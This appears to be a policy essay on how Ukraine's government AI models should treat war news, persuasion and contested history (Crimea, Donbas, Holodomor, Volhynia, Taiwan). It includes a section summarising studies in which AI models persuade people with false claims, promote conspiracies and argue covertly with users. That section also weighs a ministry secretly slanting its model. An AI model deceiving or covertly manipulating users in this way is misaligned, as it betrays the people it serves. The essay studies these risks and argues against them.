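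RTLM lied constantly about Tutsi plots, but it also named people to be killed and said where to find them, and some of that information was accurate. The station incited, gave instructions and signalled that the authorities approved, and the 10% figure covers all three together. The figure supports keeping incitement and people's whereabouts off the air, but it is weak evidence on whether a government can safely admit a defeat.

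Only the Italian study concerns a station with a reputation for telling the truth, the BBC. Gagliarducci and colleagues looked at the German occupation of 1943–45, when BBC signals reached Italy by bouncing off the upper atmosphere. Sunspots alter that layer, so reception in each town varied from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war. The researchers estimated signal strength with a broadcasting model. Nobody recorded resistance town by town, so they counted violent acts by German and fascist forces in response to it. When the signal in a town rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the number of these acts rose by almost three times the monthly average.

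Gagliarducci and colleagues attribute the effect to the BBC helping existing resistance fighters coordinate, rather than to its candour. The BBC followed its news bulletins with coded messages to resistance groups about air-drops, bombing raids and troop movements. The effect appeared in the same month as the better signal and did not persist, and it was strongest when a nearby city was about to be liberated. It weakened during Allied bombing of fixed targets, probably because the BBC was warning partisans to stay away. The study finds little sign that the broadcasts converted anyone, and towns with better reception over the whole occupation did not vote differently in 1946.

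Fascist state radio and the Allied stations in southern Italy had no measurable effect on the violence. Neither result tests whether truth works better than falsehood, because both mainly broadcast propaganda and the BBC carried coded messages. Accurate information was valuable here because people could act on it, as they can on an evacuation notice. This is a more modest point than the BBC's reputation suggests, but it may be more useful to the designers of a government app.

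### Whether the truth about losses weakens support

If the morale argument for a patriotic model is right, people who learn the true number of dead should support the war less. Adam Berinsky tested this on Americans during the Iraq war, in an experiment he described in "Assuming the Costs of War" (2007). Many respondents did not know how many American soldiers had died, and giving them the correct figure made no detectable difference to their support for the war.

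Americans in 2004 were judging a distant war that had killed about a thousand of their soldiers, and few of them expected to be called up. Ukrainians have far more at stake, so a higher casualty figure could frighten them more or make them more determined. Still, the result counts against the idea that candour about losses automatically reduces support.

British evidence supports the same conclusion but is less rigorous. The Ministry of Information began the Second World War fearing panic and put up posters across the country urging cheerfulness. Ian McLaine's history of the ministry, *Ministry of Morale* (1979), describes how officials gradually learned that people resented being lectured and coped with bad news better than expected. However, Britain did not face a land invasion, and it was on the winning side by the time officials had learned this.

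A direct test in Ukraine would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give one group the president's count of the dead and another the outside estimate with its uncertainties, then ask both about enlisting, donating and accepting a ceasefire. A month later they could show the first group the outside estimate and measure any change in its trust in the government. The ethical difficulty is manageable because every figure is already public.

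### The Ghost of Kyiv and the television marathon

Ukraine has also spread falsehoods during the war, some of them harmless. In the first days of the invasion, social media users shared stories of the "Ghost of Kyiv", a lone fighter pilot said to be shooting down Russian aircraft over the capital. Ukraine's security service credited him with ten kills, and the country's official Twitter account posted a tribute. A widely shared clip said to show him came from a flight simulator. At the end of April 2022, after newspapers had identified a dead pilot as the Ghost, the air force said the Ghost was a "superhero-legend" whom Ukrainians had created, and asked people to check their sources.

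The Ghost of Kyiv story apparently did not damage trust in Ukraine's armed forces, so those who think every official falsehood damages trust have to explain why. In December 2022, 96% of Ukrainians told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) that they trusted the armed forces. But people enjoyed the story rather than using it as information, and nobody chose whether to evacuate because of it. The air force also corrected the story itself, within about nine weeks. Nobody has measured what the story did for morale, so it cannot support the claim that useful myths work either.

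The joint news broadcast that Ukraine's television channels began on the day of the invasion is a much larger experiment. It is called United News, or informally the marathon or telethon. According to NV's *Trust in national telethon United News continues to fall* (2023), KIIS found that 69% of Ukrainians trusted it in May 2022, 48% in October 2023 and 43% that December. According to Bukvy's *Trust to TV Marathon decreases*, trust was down to 36% in February 2024, and for the first time more people distrusted the broadcast (47%) than trusted it.

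A 2025 poll by another company, Rating, found that the marathon was the least trusted news source it asked about. *Ukrainians no longer trust the “Yedine Novosti” telethon*, published by prm.ua, reports that 39% distrusted it, 24% were unsure and 19% found it hard to answer, which leaves at most about 18% who trusted it. Rating asked the question differently from KIIS, so this does not mean that trust had halved again.

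It is harder to say why trust in the marathon fell. Critics have accused it of giving the president's party too much airtime and being too cheerful about the 2023 counteroffensive, among other things, but they complain more often about one-sidedness than about making things up. Viewers also grew tired, and people who distrust Zelensky are more critical of the programme. General disappointment with the government can't be the whole explanation, because trust in Zelensky fell by 13 points in KIIS polls between May 2022 and December 2023, from 90% to 77%, while trust in the marathon fell by 26.

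The marathon is still running. Its participants told viewers in October that it had raised more than 118 million hryvnias for the armed forces in nine months, according to 1+1's *Понад 118 млн грн для Сил оборони та підтримка соціальних кампаній* (2026). A month later, 5 канал's *«Друг» Зеленського ціною в 1,6 мільярда* (2026) attacked the state's spending on it and recalled that Zelensky had once called the marathon a friend he trusted. The channel is not a neutral critic, since it is outside the marathon and has fought over its own access to digital broadcasting. But it quotes Yaroslav Yurchyshyn, who chairs parliament's committee on freedom of speech, as saying in 2025 that the stupidest thing in a war is to keep doing what brings no result.

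People who gave up on the marathon did not necessarily move to more careful sources. A survey presented on 4 November 2026 asked 2,520 residents of larger towns for the three places where they most often got news. KP.UA reports in *№1 четвертий рік поспіль* that Trukha, a network of Telegram channels, led with 19%, followed by the television channel 1+1 with 9%. Among Trukha's own users, 82% trusted its news. A ministry whose one-sided coverage drives its audience away may therefore lose it to the sources that post fastest.

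### How well AI models persuade

Television and radio send everyone the same message, while a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or a model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how many points opinion moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

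| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Debaters who trained against the model that had beaten them closed only part of the gap. The model lost its whole advantage when researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, because its strength was how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it.

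The most important finding for the argument about candour is that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to their feeling that the other side had lied. These findings are correlational because the study did not randomly assign models to be truthful or untruthful.

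A related experiment, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were free to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, and the people they misled trusted AI more afterwards. But debunking produced more of the very large changes of mind, and a later correction undid the false persuasion. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the conspiracies.

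So falsehood can persuade people, at least in the short term. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

Covert persuasion over a longer period had much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 people into three groups. One used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

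They conclude that experiments with compulsory conversations exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar case in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, which finds no evidence of the laboratory results in real politics, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have the same models. A ministry tempted to secretly slant Siaivo would risk exposure by a newspaper, and a gain of one point is too small to justify that risk.

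### What carries over to a public model

A single point could still underestimate the effect in Ukraine. Most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, whereas the war touches much of what a Ukrainian might ask a government app, from conscription to heating. The experiment also measured opinions that people already held. A user who has no idea how many soldiers have died may well accept a model's figure of 50,000. The stealth result is a reason to expect little political gain from a slant, but it does not show that false facts are harmless.

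The Croatian listeners are a relevant precedent for Diia and Mriia. They tuned in for entertainment and heard nationalist content too, much as people will come to Diia for a certificate or to Mriia for homework. Such a service can reach people who would never choose political content, which makes a bad tone more harmful and a good answer more valuable.

People may also be less guarded with a model than with a television presenter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion with a language model, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less because they thought its position was fixed, and they were persuaded more. If this holds for serious subjects, the builder has even more responsibility for accuracy, since users are neither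 good at spotting errors nor inclined to object.

Lasswell's rule about exposure is harder to satisfy with a chatbot than it was with radio. Once a broadcast ended, few listeners could prove what they had heard. Anyone who downloads Siaivo will be able to question it about Przewodów and publish the answers. A lie in the model would probably be exposed while the war was still going on, and it would be attributed to the ministry, whereas Delmer's stations had no acknowledged author.

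A public model can still argue. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, researchers told some participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, and the warning did not detectably reduce the effect. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. On policy questions, however, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent weakened its effect on all 60 British issues in the study.

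This division is convenient for a ministry. Siaivo can tell a pupil that it is going to argue against the claim that Ukraine staged the Bucha killings, and then set out the satellite images and witness accounts. The warning would reduce its persuasiveness most on questions such as whether to accept a ceasefire, where a government chatbot should not be persuading anyone.

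## Contested historical and territorial claims, and who decides what is settled

Somebody must decide which questions have an answer before a public model can reject the claim that Ukraine staged the Bucha killings yet stay neutral on a ceasefire. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has already promised an answer on Crimea, headlining a June 2025 interview with Mykhailo Fedorov with the assurance that the model "will definitely know whose Crimea it is".

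Someone who asks "Whose is Crimea?" may be asking who governs it, which state it belongs to under international law, what its residents want, or whether Ukraine should give it up for peace. Russia governs Crimea, but it belongs to Ukraine under international law. Nobody can freely measure what its residents want, and only Ukrainians can decide whether to give it up.

### Five kinds of claim

Most disputed subjects contain several kinds of claim, so it is more useful to sort the claims than the subjects.

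| Kind of claim | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by evidence | Armed Russian soldiers seized Crimea's parliament in February 2014 | State it and explain how people know |
| Settled in law but denied by one side | Crimea belongs to Ukraine | State the law, say who holds the territory, and report the denial as a denial |
| Open among historians | Stalin meant to destroy the Ukrainians as a nation | Explain the main positions and the evidence for each |
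| A matter of values or identity | Ukraine should trade land for peace | Describe the positions and leave the choice to the user |
| Not yet known | Russian forces caused the explosion that killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners at Olenivka in July 2022 | Say what investigators have established, what is missing and when the information dates from |

Some facts about an event may be known even when responsibility for it is not. Russia, which holds Olenivka, blamed the explosion there on an American-made HIMARS rocket fired by Ukraine. The UN human rights office concluded a year later that it was not a HIMARS, but UN investigators never got safe access to the site, so they could not establish who was responsible.

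A contested claim can also become settled, so whoever sorts claims for a model needs a way to revise the list. For decades the Soviet Union blamed Germany for the murder of some 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners at Katyn and elsewhere in 1940. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev admitted that the Soviet secret police had killed them, and the documents that Moscow released in 1992 included the order.

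### Crimea

On 27 March 2014 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 68/262, which affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and called on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. The vote was 100 to 11 with 58 abstentions, and *Territorial integrity of Ukraine* (UN General Assembly, 2014) lists another 24 members as not voting.

The resolution is not binding, and Ukraine's legal case doesn't depend on it. The UN Charter forbids states from taking territory by force. Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, first in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, when Ukraine gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons, and again in a 1997 treaty.

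Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, argued against the resolution before the vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Calling upon States Not to Recognize Changes* (2014), he said that Crimeans had exercised their right to self-determination in the referendum of 16 March, that Crimea had long been part of Russia, and that an "arbitrary decision" had transferred it to Ukraine in 1954. He also said that the new government in Kyiv had revoked the status of the Russian language.

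Some of this is true. Soviet leaders transferred Crimea in 1954 without asking its people. Ukraine's parliament voted to repeal a law that protected the Russian language, but the acting president did not sign the repeal, so the law stayed in force. None of this gave Russia a right to send troops. Russian troops had taken over the peninsula before the referendum, and the ballot had no option to keep Crimea's status as it was.

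Russian officials often cite Kosovo. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law, but the judges noted in the same opinion that such declarations can be illegal when they are connected with an unlawful use of force.

Several states that abstained gave reasons other than support for Russia. China asked for a balanced approach and said the vote would complicate matters, though it also said it respected every state's territorial integrity. El Salvador objected that the resolution did not call for dialogue, and Jamaica said the text would delay a peaceful solution. Vote counts also change with a resolution's wording. In October 2022, 143 states voted to condemn Russia's annexation of four more Ukrainian regions. Two months later, a resolution on human rights in Crimea got only 82 votes, with 80 abstentions, although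 Crimea's legal status had not changed.

In April 2014, 91% of Crimean residents surveyed by the Pew Research Center said the referendum had been free and fair, a result that is awkward for Kyiv. People may have been afraid to say anything else to a stranger a month after the annexation, and many Crimean Tatars had boycotted the vote. Still, the survey is evidence that many Crimeans welcomed Russian rule, and a truthful model should not hide it. It doesn't affect the law, because annexation by force is illegal even when it is popular.

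A model that took Ukraine's side might answer the question "Whose is Crimea?" like this:

> Crimea is Ukraine. Russia seized it in 2014, the whole world has rejected the annexation, and the people of Crimea are waiting for liberation.

A model that was even-handed in the crudest sense might answer:

Ukraine and Russia both claim Crimea. Russia cites a 2014 referendum. In a UN vote that year, 100 states supported Ukraine's position and 93 voted against it, abstained or did not vote.

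A model that followed the evidence might answer:

Crimea is part of Ukraine under international law, but Russia has controlled it since its troops seized it in 2014. Russia says residents chose to join it in a referendum, but they voted under military occupation, and most states do not recognise the result. Many residents did support joining Russia at the time, though nobody can reliably measure opinion there now.

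The patriotic answer states the law correctly but adds two claims that a sceptical reader in Simferopol could refute from personal experience. The even-handed answer adds up the numbers correctly, but counting China and Jamaica on Russia's side makes the legal position look like a near tie. An even-handed model that gave sources due weight would produce something close to the third answer. Ukraine gains almost nothing from a biased answer here, because the law already supports its claim.

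### Russia's part in the Donbas war

Danylo Tsvok wanted no doubt about the causes of the war in the east or the nature of the two "people's republics". The European Court of Human Rights has since answered part of that. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided on 9 July 2025, it held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in the separatist areas from May 2014 onwards, including killings and torture, and for shooting down flight MH17.

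At an earlier stage of the case, the judges had found it proved beyond reasonable doubt that Russian military personnel were active in Donbas from April 2014 and that Russia had deployed troops there on a large scale by August. In their view, Russia had effective control of the separatist areas from 11 May 2014. Russia stopped taking part in the case after the full-scale invasion in February 2022, but its lawyers had argued its side at a hearing the month before. The Kremlin called the 2025 judgment void.

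So a model can state firmly that Russia armed, directed and fought alongside the separatists. But the court was deciding who was legally responsible, and historians still disagree about how the fighting began. Serhiy Kudelia argued in "Domestic Sources of the Donbas Insurgency" (2014) that the revolt was mainly home-grown, fed by resentment of the new government and the collapse of the state's authority. Jakob Hauter, in *Russia's Overlooked Invasion* (2023), used open sources to examine the critical moments of 2014 and concluded that Russia's actions were the main cause. Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer who led the armed seizure of Sloviansk in April 2014, later boasted that he had pulled the trigger of the war.

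Hauter's argument is stronger, and I think most readers of the court's findings would agree, but Kudelia's evidence of local anger is still relevant.

 A pupil who hears nothing about that anger will not understand why some residents joined in.

What should happen to Donbas now is a different kind of question, and a decree could change the facts it depends on. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) relays a report that the American peace plan includes a demilitarized zone there, and that Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in exchange for investment and EU membership. NV (2026), citing The Economist, reports that American negotiators suggested in November that the borders of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions be redrawn. Vladimir Putin could then claim all of Donbas on paper while Ukraine kept the cities it holds.

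If Kyiv agreed to a deal that redrew the borders of Donetsk region, the correct answer to "Does Russia control the whole of Donetsk region?" could change from no to yes without any troops moving. A model would have to explain which borders it meant. Whether Ukraine should accept such a deal is for Ukrainians to decide.

### The Holodomor

In 1932 and 1933 millions starved in Soviet Ukraine, in a famine that Ukrainians call the Holodomor. Ukrainian demographers put the excess deaths at about 3.9 million. Historians agree that Stalin's government caused the famine by forcing peasants into collective farms and seizing their grain, and that some measures hit Ukraine especially hard. In January 1933, for instance, Stalin ordered officials to prevent starving peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a nearby region of Russia with many Ukrainians.

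The dispute over the Holodomor is about the word "genocide". The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, in whole or in part. Norman Naimark argues in *Stalin's Genocides* (2010) that the famine qualifies. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, in *The Years of Hunger* (2004), hold Stalin responsible for the deaths but find no plan to starve Ukrainians as such. Kazakhstan complicates the argument, because more than a third of all Kazakhs died in the famine there, a larger share than in Ukraine. Anne Applebaum, in *Red Famine* (2017), thinks the Holodomor fits the lawyer Raphael Lemkin's original idea of genocide better than the treaty's narrower definition.

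The Ukrainian parliament recognised the famine as genocide in 2006, and the European Parliament and the German Bundestag did so in 2022. The Russian parliament declared in 2008 that there was no historical evidence of a famine organised along ethnic lines. A model should report these as votes, because they show what politicians believe or want to be seen to believe. It should state flatly that Stalin's policies killed millions of Ukrainians, and explain why scholars who accept this still disagree about what he intended.

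State bodies can claim too much even when the basic facts support them. In 2021 Ukraine's national Holodomor museum promoted a figure of 10.5 million deaths, and Ukrainian demographers and historians objected. A model that learned the museum's figure would give Russian propagandists an easy error to expose.

### Volhynia, 1943

Poland is one of Ukraine's most important allies, and the two countries disagree about what Ukrainian nationalists did to Poles during the Second World War. In 1943 the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), which was fighting for an independent Ukraine, attacked Polish villages across Volhynia, then under German occupation. On 11 July alone its units struck about a hundred places. They killed whole families, often with axes and farm tools.

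No serious historian denies that the UPA murdered Polish civilians on a huge scale. Historians generally estimate that 40,000 to 60,000 Poles died in Volhynia, and up to about 100,000 including neighbouring eastern Galicia and the following two years. Polish units also killed Ukrainian civilians, an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 over the whole conflict.

The Polish parliament called the killings genocide in 2016, and the Ukrainian parliament condemned that decision weeks later. Grzegorz Motyka, a leading Polish historian of the subject, describes a planned campaign to clear the region of Poles. Volodymyr Viatrovych, who led the Ukrainian Institute of National Remembrance from 2014 to 2019, describes a second Polish–Ukrainian war, with atrocities on both sides and less central planning. Many other historians, including the American Timothy Snyder, have called the killings ethnic cleansing.

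The subject is still sensitive. Ukraine blocked Polish searches for victims' remains in 2017 and lifted the ban only in late 2024. In August 2026, 5 канал advertised an interview with the Ukrainian journalist Vakhtang Kipiani about why Poles "inflate" the issue.

Suppose a pupil using Mriia asks what the UPA did to the Poles of Volhynia. A model that took Ukraine's side might answer:

> In 1943 Poles and Ukrainians in Volhynia were caught in a tragic conflict that cost both peoples many lives. The UPA was fighting both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union for Ukraine's independence. Moscow uses this subject to divide Ukraine from Poland.

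A crudely even-handed model might answer:

> Poland considers these events a genocide committed by Ukrainian nationalists, while many Ukrainians consider them a war in which both sides killed civilians.

A model that followed the evidence might answer:

> UPA units killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians, including children, in Volhynia in 1943 to drive Poles out of the region. Polish units also killed Ukrainian civilians, though far fewer. Poland calls the UPA's campaign genocide, many historians call it ethnic cleansing, and some Ukrainian historians dispute how far UPA leaders planned it.

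A ministry could defend every sentence of the patriotic answer, including the one about Moscow, but the pupil would not learn from it who killed whom. The patriotic answer on Crimea mostly exaggerated a sound case, whereas this one leaves out the main fact, and a Polish teenager with the same homework would notice at once. The even-handed answer names a perpetrator only as Poland's opinion, so it presents a documented massacre as a difference of national viewpoint.

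Comparing how a model describes Volhynia and the Holodomor is a useful check on how it applies the word "genocide". In both cases, whether the word fits depends on the same legal definition and on what the perpetrators intended. The Holodomor killed far more people, but in Volhynia the killers plainly chose their victims by nationality. A model applies two standards if it calls the Holodomor genocide without qualification but presents the word as a Polish opinion when describing Volhynia. Testers could give the model the facts of each case with the names removed and ask whether the definition fits.

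### Abuses by Ukrainian forces

In March 2023 the UN human rights office reported on the first year of the full-scale war. Its monitors had documented that Ukrainian forces killed 25 Russian soldiers who had been taken prisoner, had surrendered or could no longer fight, and that Russian forces killed 15 Ukrainians in the same circumstances. Ukrainian authorities were investigating cases involving 22 of the Russian victims, but the monitors knew of no prosecutions.

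Leaving out the UN monitors' other findings could make Ukraine look like the worse offender. In February 2025 they reported that Russian forces had executed 79 captured or surrendering Ukrainians in 24 incidents since the previous August. They had documented one killing of a wounded Russian soldier by Ukrainian forces in 2024. A UN report from June 2023 covered 864 cases of arbitrary detention of civilians by Russia and 75 by Ukraine. The Russian total is probably the more incomplete, because Ukraine had let the monitors into almost all its places of detention and Russia had let them into none.

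The individual findings of Ukrainian abuses are settled by evidence, though some cases are still under investigation. The dispute is mainly about what the findings mean taken together. Russian officials cite them to suggest that both armies behave alike, and some Ukrainians regard any mention of them as helping the enemy. A model can answer both by giving the findings, their dates and the difference in scale. If it volunteers Russian abuses but mentions Ukrainian ones only when a user presses for them, it will confirm the suspicion of a reader in Donetsk that it favours Ukraine.

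### Taiwan

Taiwan is a good test of this sorting, because the relationship between control and law is different there. Evidence settles that the government in Taipei controls Taiwan and that the People's Republic of China has never governed it. Beijing says that Taiwan belongs to China, and cites UN General Assembly resolution 2758 of 1971, which gave China's seat at the UN to the People's Republic.

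Resolution 2758 does not mention Taiwan, and the United States and several of its allies say it did not decide the island's status. Japan gave up its claim to Taiwan in the 1951 peace treaty, which did not name a new owner. Only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taipei, but many of the others merely "acknowledge" or "take note of" Beijing's claim, wording their diplomats chose to avoid accepting it.

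Lawyers disagree about Taiwan's legal status, so it would be wrong to treat the case like Crimea's, which has a clear legal answer that one side denies. The sorting works well with a small change that allows a claim to be open among lawyers as well as among historians. Who governs Taiwan is a fact, its legal status is open, and whether its people should seek independence, unification or neither is a matter of values and identity.

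The Taiwanese government sponsors the model TAIDE and would probably like it to treat the island's sovereignty as settled, just as China requires its companies' models to treat unification as settled. A careful answer from TAIDE would be that Taiwan governs itself, that Beijing's reading of UN resolution 2758 is disputed, and that Taiwan's own parties disagree about the island's relationship with China.

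### Siaivo's history track

In August 2025 the ministry and Kyivstar named the four people who would set standards for Siaivo and check that the developers follow them. Of the four, according to dev.ua's *Who will shape the brain of Ukrainian AI*, Oleksii Molchanovskyi of the Ukrainian Catholic University leads on science and technology, Olena Andriienko of the advertising group Publicis leads on ethics and law, and Yuliia Chernobrov, who heads the state commission on language standards, leads on linguistics.

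The fourth lead, the historian Oleksandr Alferov, is responsible for historical context and for minimising cultural bias in the model's answers. The Cabinet of Ministers had appointed him head of the Ukrainian Institute of National Remembrance that June. The Institute is a government body responsible for public memory, including memorials, the removal of Soviet and Russian names, and education about the Holodomor.

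This expert structure, which the government site Digital State calls "independent", may well be independent of Kyivstar, but two of its four leads run state bodies. The ministry also coordinates the experts' work, according to Ekonomichna Pravda. The ministry's separate advisory committee on AI does not provide a second opinion on history. Molchanovskyi chairs it too, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *AI Committee* lists lawyers, engineers, economists and a computer science teacher, but describes nobody as a historian.

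In an interview with Espreso in June 2026, Alferov called the fight against propaganda one of the cornerstones of the Institute's work. He said that Ukrainian history had spent centuries on the defensive and that it was time for a "reconquista", in which Ukraine would strike at the enemy with its own historical narratives, which he said should rest on historical truth.

Some of his examples show how hard it is to do that job while minimising bias. He listed the claim that the UPA was an "army of criminals" as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The phrase is unfair as a description of everyone who served in it, but the UPA did commit mass murder in Volhynia. An expert who labels the slogan propaganda must be careful not to dismiss the massacre as propaganda too.

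He also described medieval Rus, the state centred on Kyiv from the ninth to the thirteenth century, as a Ukrainian state whose heritage Russia claims for itself alone. Putin's claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people rests on a similar use of Rus. In *The Origins of the Slavic Nations* (2006), the Harvard historian Serhii Plokhy warns against reading modern nations back into that period. A careful model would tell a pupil that Rus was centred on Kyiv, that Ukrainians, Belarusians and Russians all trace part of their history to it, and that its people did not think of themselves as belonging to any of these modern nations.

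Alferov is only one of more than 70 experts, and the others may well correct him. The ministry sought historians, cultural experts and "specialists in countering propaganda" for his track. The propaganda specialists are useful for spotting false claims that help Russia, but have little professional reason to look for false claims that help Ukraine. The committee's announcements name its tracks and leads but give no procedure for settling disagreements among its members.

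### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so whoever writes the key decides which claims count as settled. Tsvok told RBC-Ukraine that the team was preparing benchmarks to measure, among other things, how well the model knows Ukrainian history. According to InternetUA, the criteria for testing Siaivo include resistance to disinformation and bias.

Those criteria can't be applied until someone decides what counts as disinformation. If the answer key lists "The UPA carried out ethnic cleansing in Volhynia" as a Russian narrative, a truthful model will lose marks for saying so, and the developers will train it to stop. Digital State described the planned tests as "proprietary", which might mean only that the team writes its own tests. The ministry's public leaderboard is more open but tests little disputed history.

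Russia has built its own benchmark, SLAVA, with about 14,000 sensitive questions on history, political science, sociology and geography, each scored for how provocative it is. Шарафетдинов, Полукошко and the colleagues who worked on it, most of them at the academy that trains Russia's civil servants, hope it will help to form Russia's "ideological sovereignty". A Russian official could call SLAVA's answer key factual, just as a Ukrainian official could call Siaivo's factual. Outsiders can judge either claim only by reading the questions and checking the answers against sources that neither government controls.

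### The official messages on Crimea

Ukrainian officials have already sorted many claims about Crimea. *Key Messages on Crimea* lists 85 statements for civil servants, members of parliament, journalists and others to use in public. Its introduction says that the document cannot be published in full and that people should use individual messages as needed, but a Ukrainian city council has put the whole list on its website.

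The list mixes all the kinds of claim without labelling them. Good evidence supports the claim that Russia's aggression began in February 2014 with the invasion of Crimea. The description of Crimea as Ukrainian territory under Russian occupation is the settled legal position. The claim that sanctions "work" is a contested judgement about economics and politics, and the claim that territorial concessions prolong the war is a prediction. The statement that Ukrainians are united in wanting Crimea back describes public opinion, which polls can test. The promise that Crimea will again be a place of peaceful coexistence is a hope.

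According to another message, Crimea is not a "territorial dispute". This is sensible if it means Russia's claim doesn't make Ukraine's title doubtful. But states often deny that a dispute exists when they want to avoid discussing it. Russia calls the question of Crimea closed, and Japan says there is no territorial dispute over the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. A model can call Crimea occupied Ukrainian territory and still describe what Russia says about it.

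Press officers are entitled to write lists like this, but the same sentences may reach Siaivo's training text through ministries, members of parliament, newspapers and charities, and so look like agreement among many separate sources. The developers could search their training text for all 85 messages and keep one labelled copy of the list.

### Memory laws

Memory laws, which fix an official account of the past or penalise people who deny it, put pressure on whoever decides which historical claims are settled. A 2006 Ukrainian law recognises the Holodomor as genocide and makes public denial unlawful, but sets no penalty. A 2015 law honours fighters for Ukraine's independence, including members of the UPA, and makes it unlawful to deny that their struggle was legitimate. About 70 scholars, many of them sympathetic to Ukraine, signed an open letter warning that the 2015 law would stifle debate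 about the UPA. Another law in the same package opened the archives of the Soviet secret police, which helped historians greatly.

Article 436-2 of Ukraine's criminal code, passed in March 2022, bears more directly on a model. It makes it a crime, punishable by prison, to justify or deny Russia's aggression, including by presenting it as an "internal civil conflict". Parliament passed it days after the full-scale invasion, when Russian propagandists were using that phrase. But a cautious lawyer at Kyivstar might worry that a fair summary of Kudelia's work on the local causes of the Donbas revolt could also break the law, and have the model avoid the subject.

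Russian law is much harsher in practice. Since 2014 it has criminalised knowingly spreading false information about Soviet actions in the Second World War. In 2016 a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin, a car mechanic, 200,000 roubles for sharing an article which stated that Germany and the Soviet Union had jointly attacked Poland in 1939, although both had invaded that September. In 2021 Russia banned people from publicly equating the two states' roles in the war, and its Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, the country's best-known organisation researching Soviet repression.

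Allies pass memory laws too. In 2018 Poland made it a crime to deny the crimes of "Ukrainian nationalists", and a year later its Constitutional Tribunal struck out those words as too vague.

The defensible laws are those that nobody can break by making a well-supported statement. Luzgin broke a law by making such a statement. Ukraine could reduce the risk for Siaivo by stating in law that an accurate account of the evidence or of scholarly debate never counts as denial, whether a person or a model gives it. Until then, the developers should list in the model's published rules every answer they changed for legal reasons.

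### Should state experts do the sorting?

There is a good case for letting a state body decide which claims are settled. Someone has to decide, and the likely alternative is an American company whose staff know far less about Volhynia. Unlike the phone company Kyivstar, a public institute employs specialists who can read the documents in the original, keeps archives, and answers to an elected government.

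State historians have sometimes reached conclusions that were unwelcome in their own country. For decades, a monument in Jedwabne, Poland, attributed the July 1941 murder of the town's Jews to the Germans, who occupied the area at the time. After the historian Jan Gross challenged this account in *Neighbors* (2000), Poland's Institute of National Remembrance investigated. It concluded that Polish residents had carried out the killings with German encouragement, and it estimated at least 340 victims, compared with the 1,600 Gross had accepted.

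But Poland was at peace, and the institute's leaders at the time were willing to endure political abuse. Later Polish governments chose leaders with more patriotic priorities. Ukraine's institute also changes with its head, whom the government can dismiss at will. And it is a party to several of the disputes it would judge. It helped design the 2015 laws, and a former director is a main participant in the argument about Volhynia. Nobody would let the Polish institute alone write the answer key on Volhynia, and the same objection applies to the Ukrainian one.

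Alferov and his colleagues could still supply documents, draft answers and object to other people's drafts. But the final decision on disputed history should belong to people who don't also have the job of winning the argument. The ministry could easily separate the two roles within its committee.

Foreign historians would help most where Ukraine differs with a friendly country. Polish and Ukrainian historians set a precedent in a series of seminars that began in the 1990s, where they discussed the conflict of the 1940s and published their conclusions along with the points on which they still disagreed. Alferov told Espreso that his Institute had recently helped organise a large congress of Polish and Ukrainian historians, so he already has the contacts. On Soviet history, the ministry could invite Russian researchers from Memorial who now work in exile and could not credibly be accused of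 serving the Kremlin.

Foreign experts have loyalties too. A panel of Polish historians might be as one-sided about Volhynia as a panel of Ukrainians, and some Western specialists were slow to take Ukrainian evidence seriously because they had trained in Moscow. A mixed panel works better than an entirely foreign one if its members must give reasons and sources.

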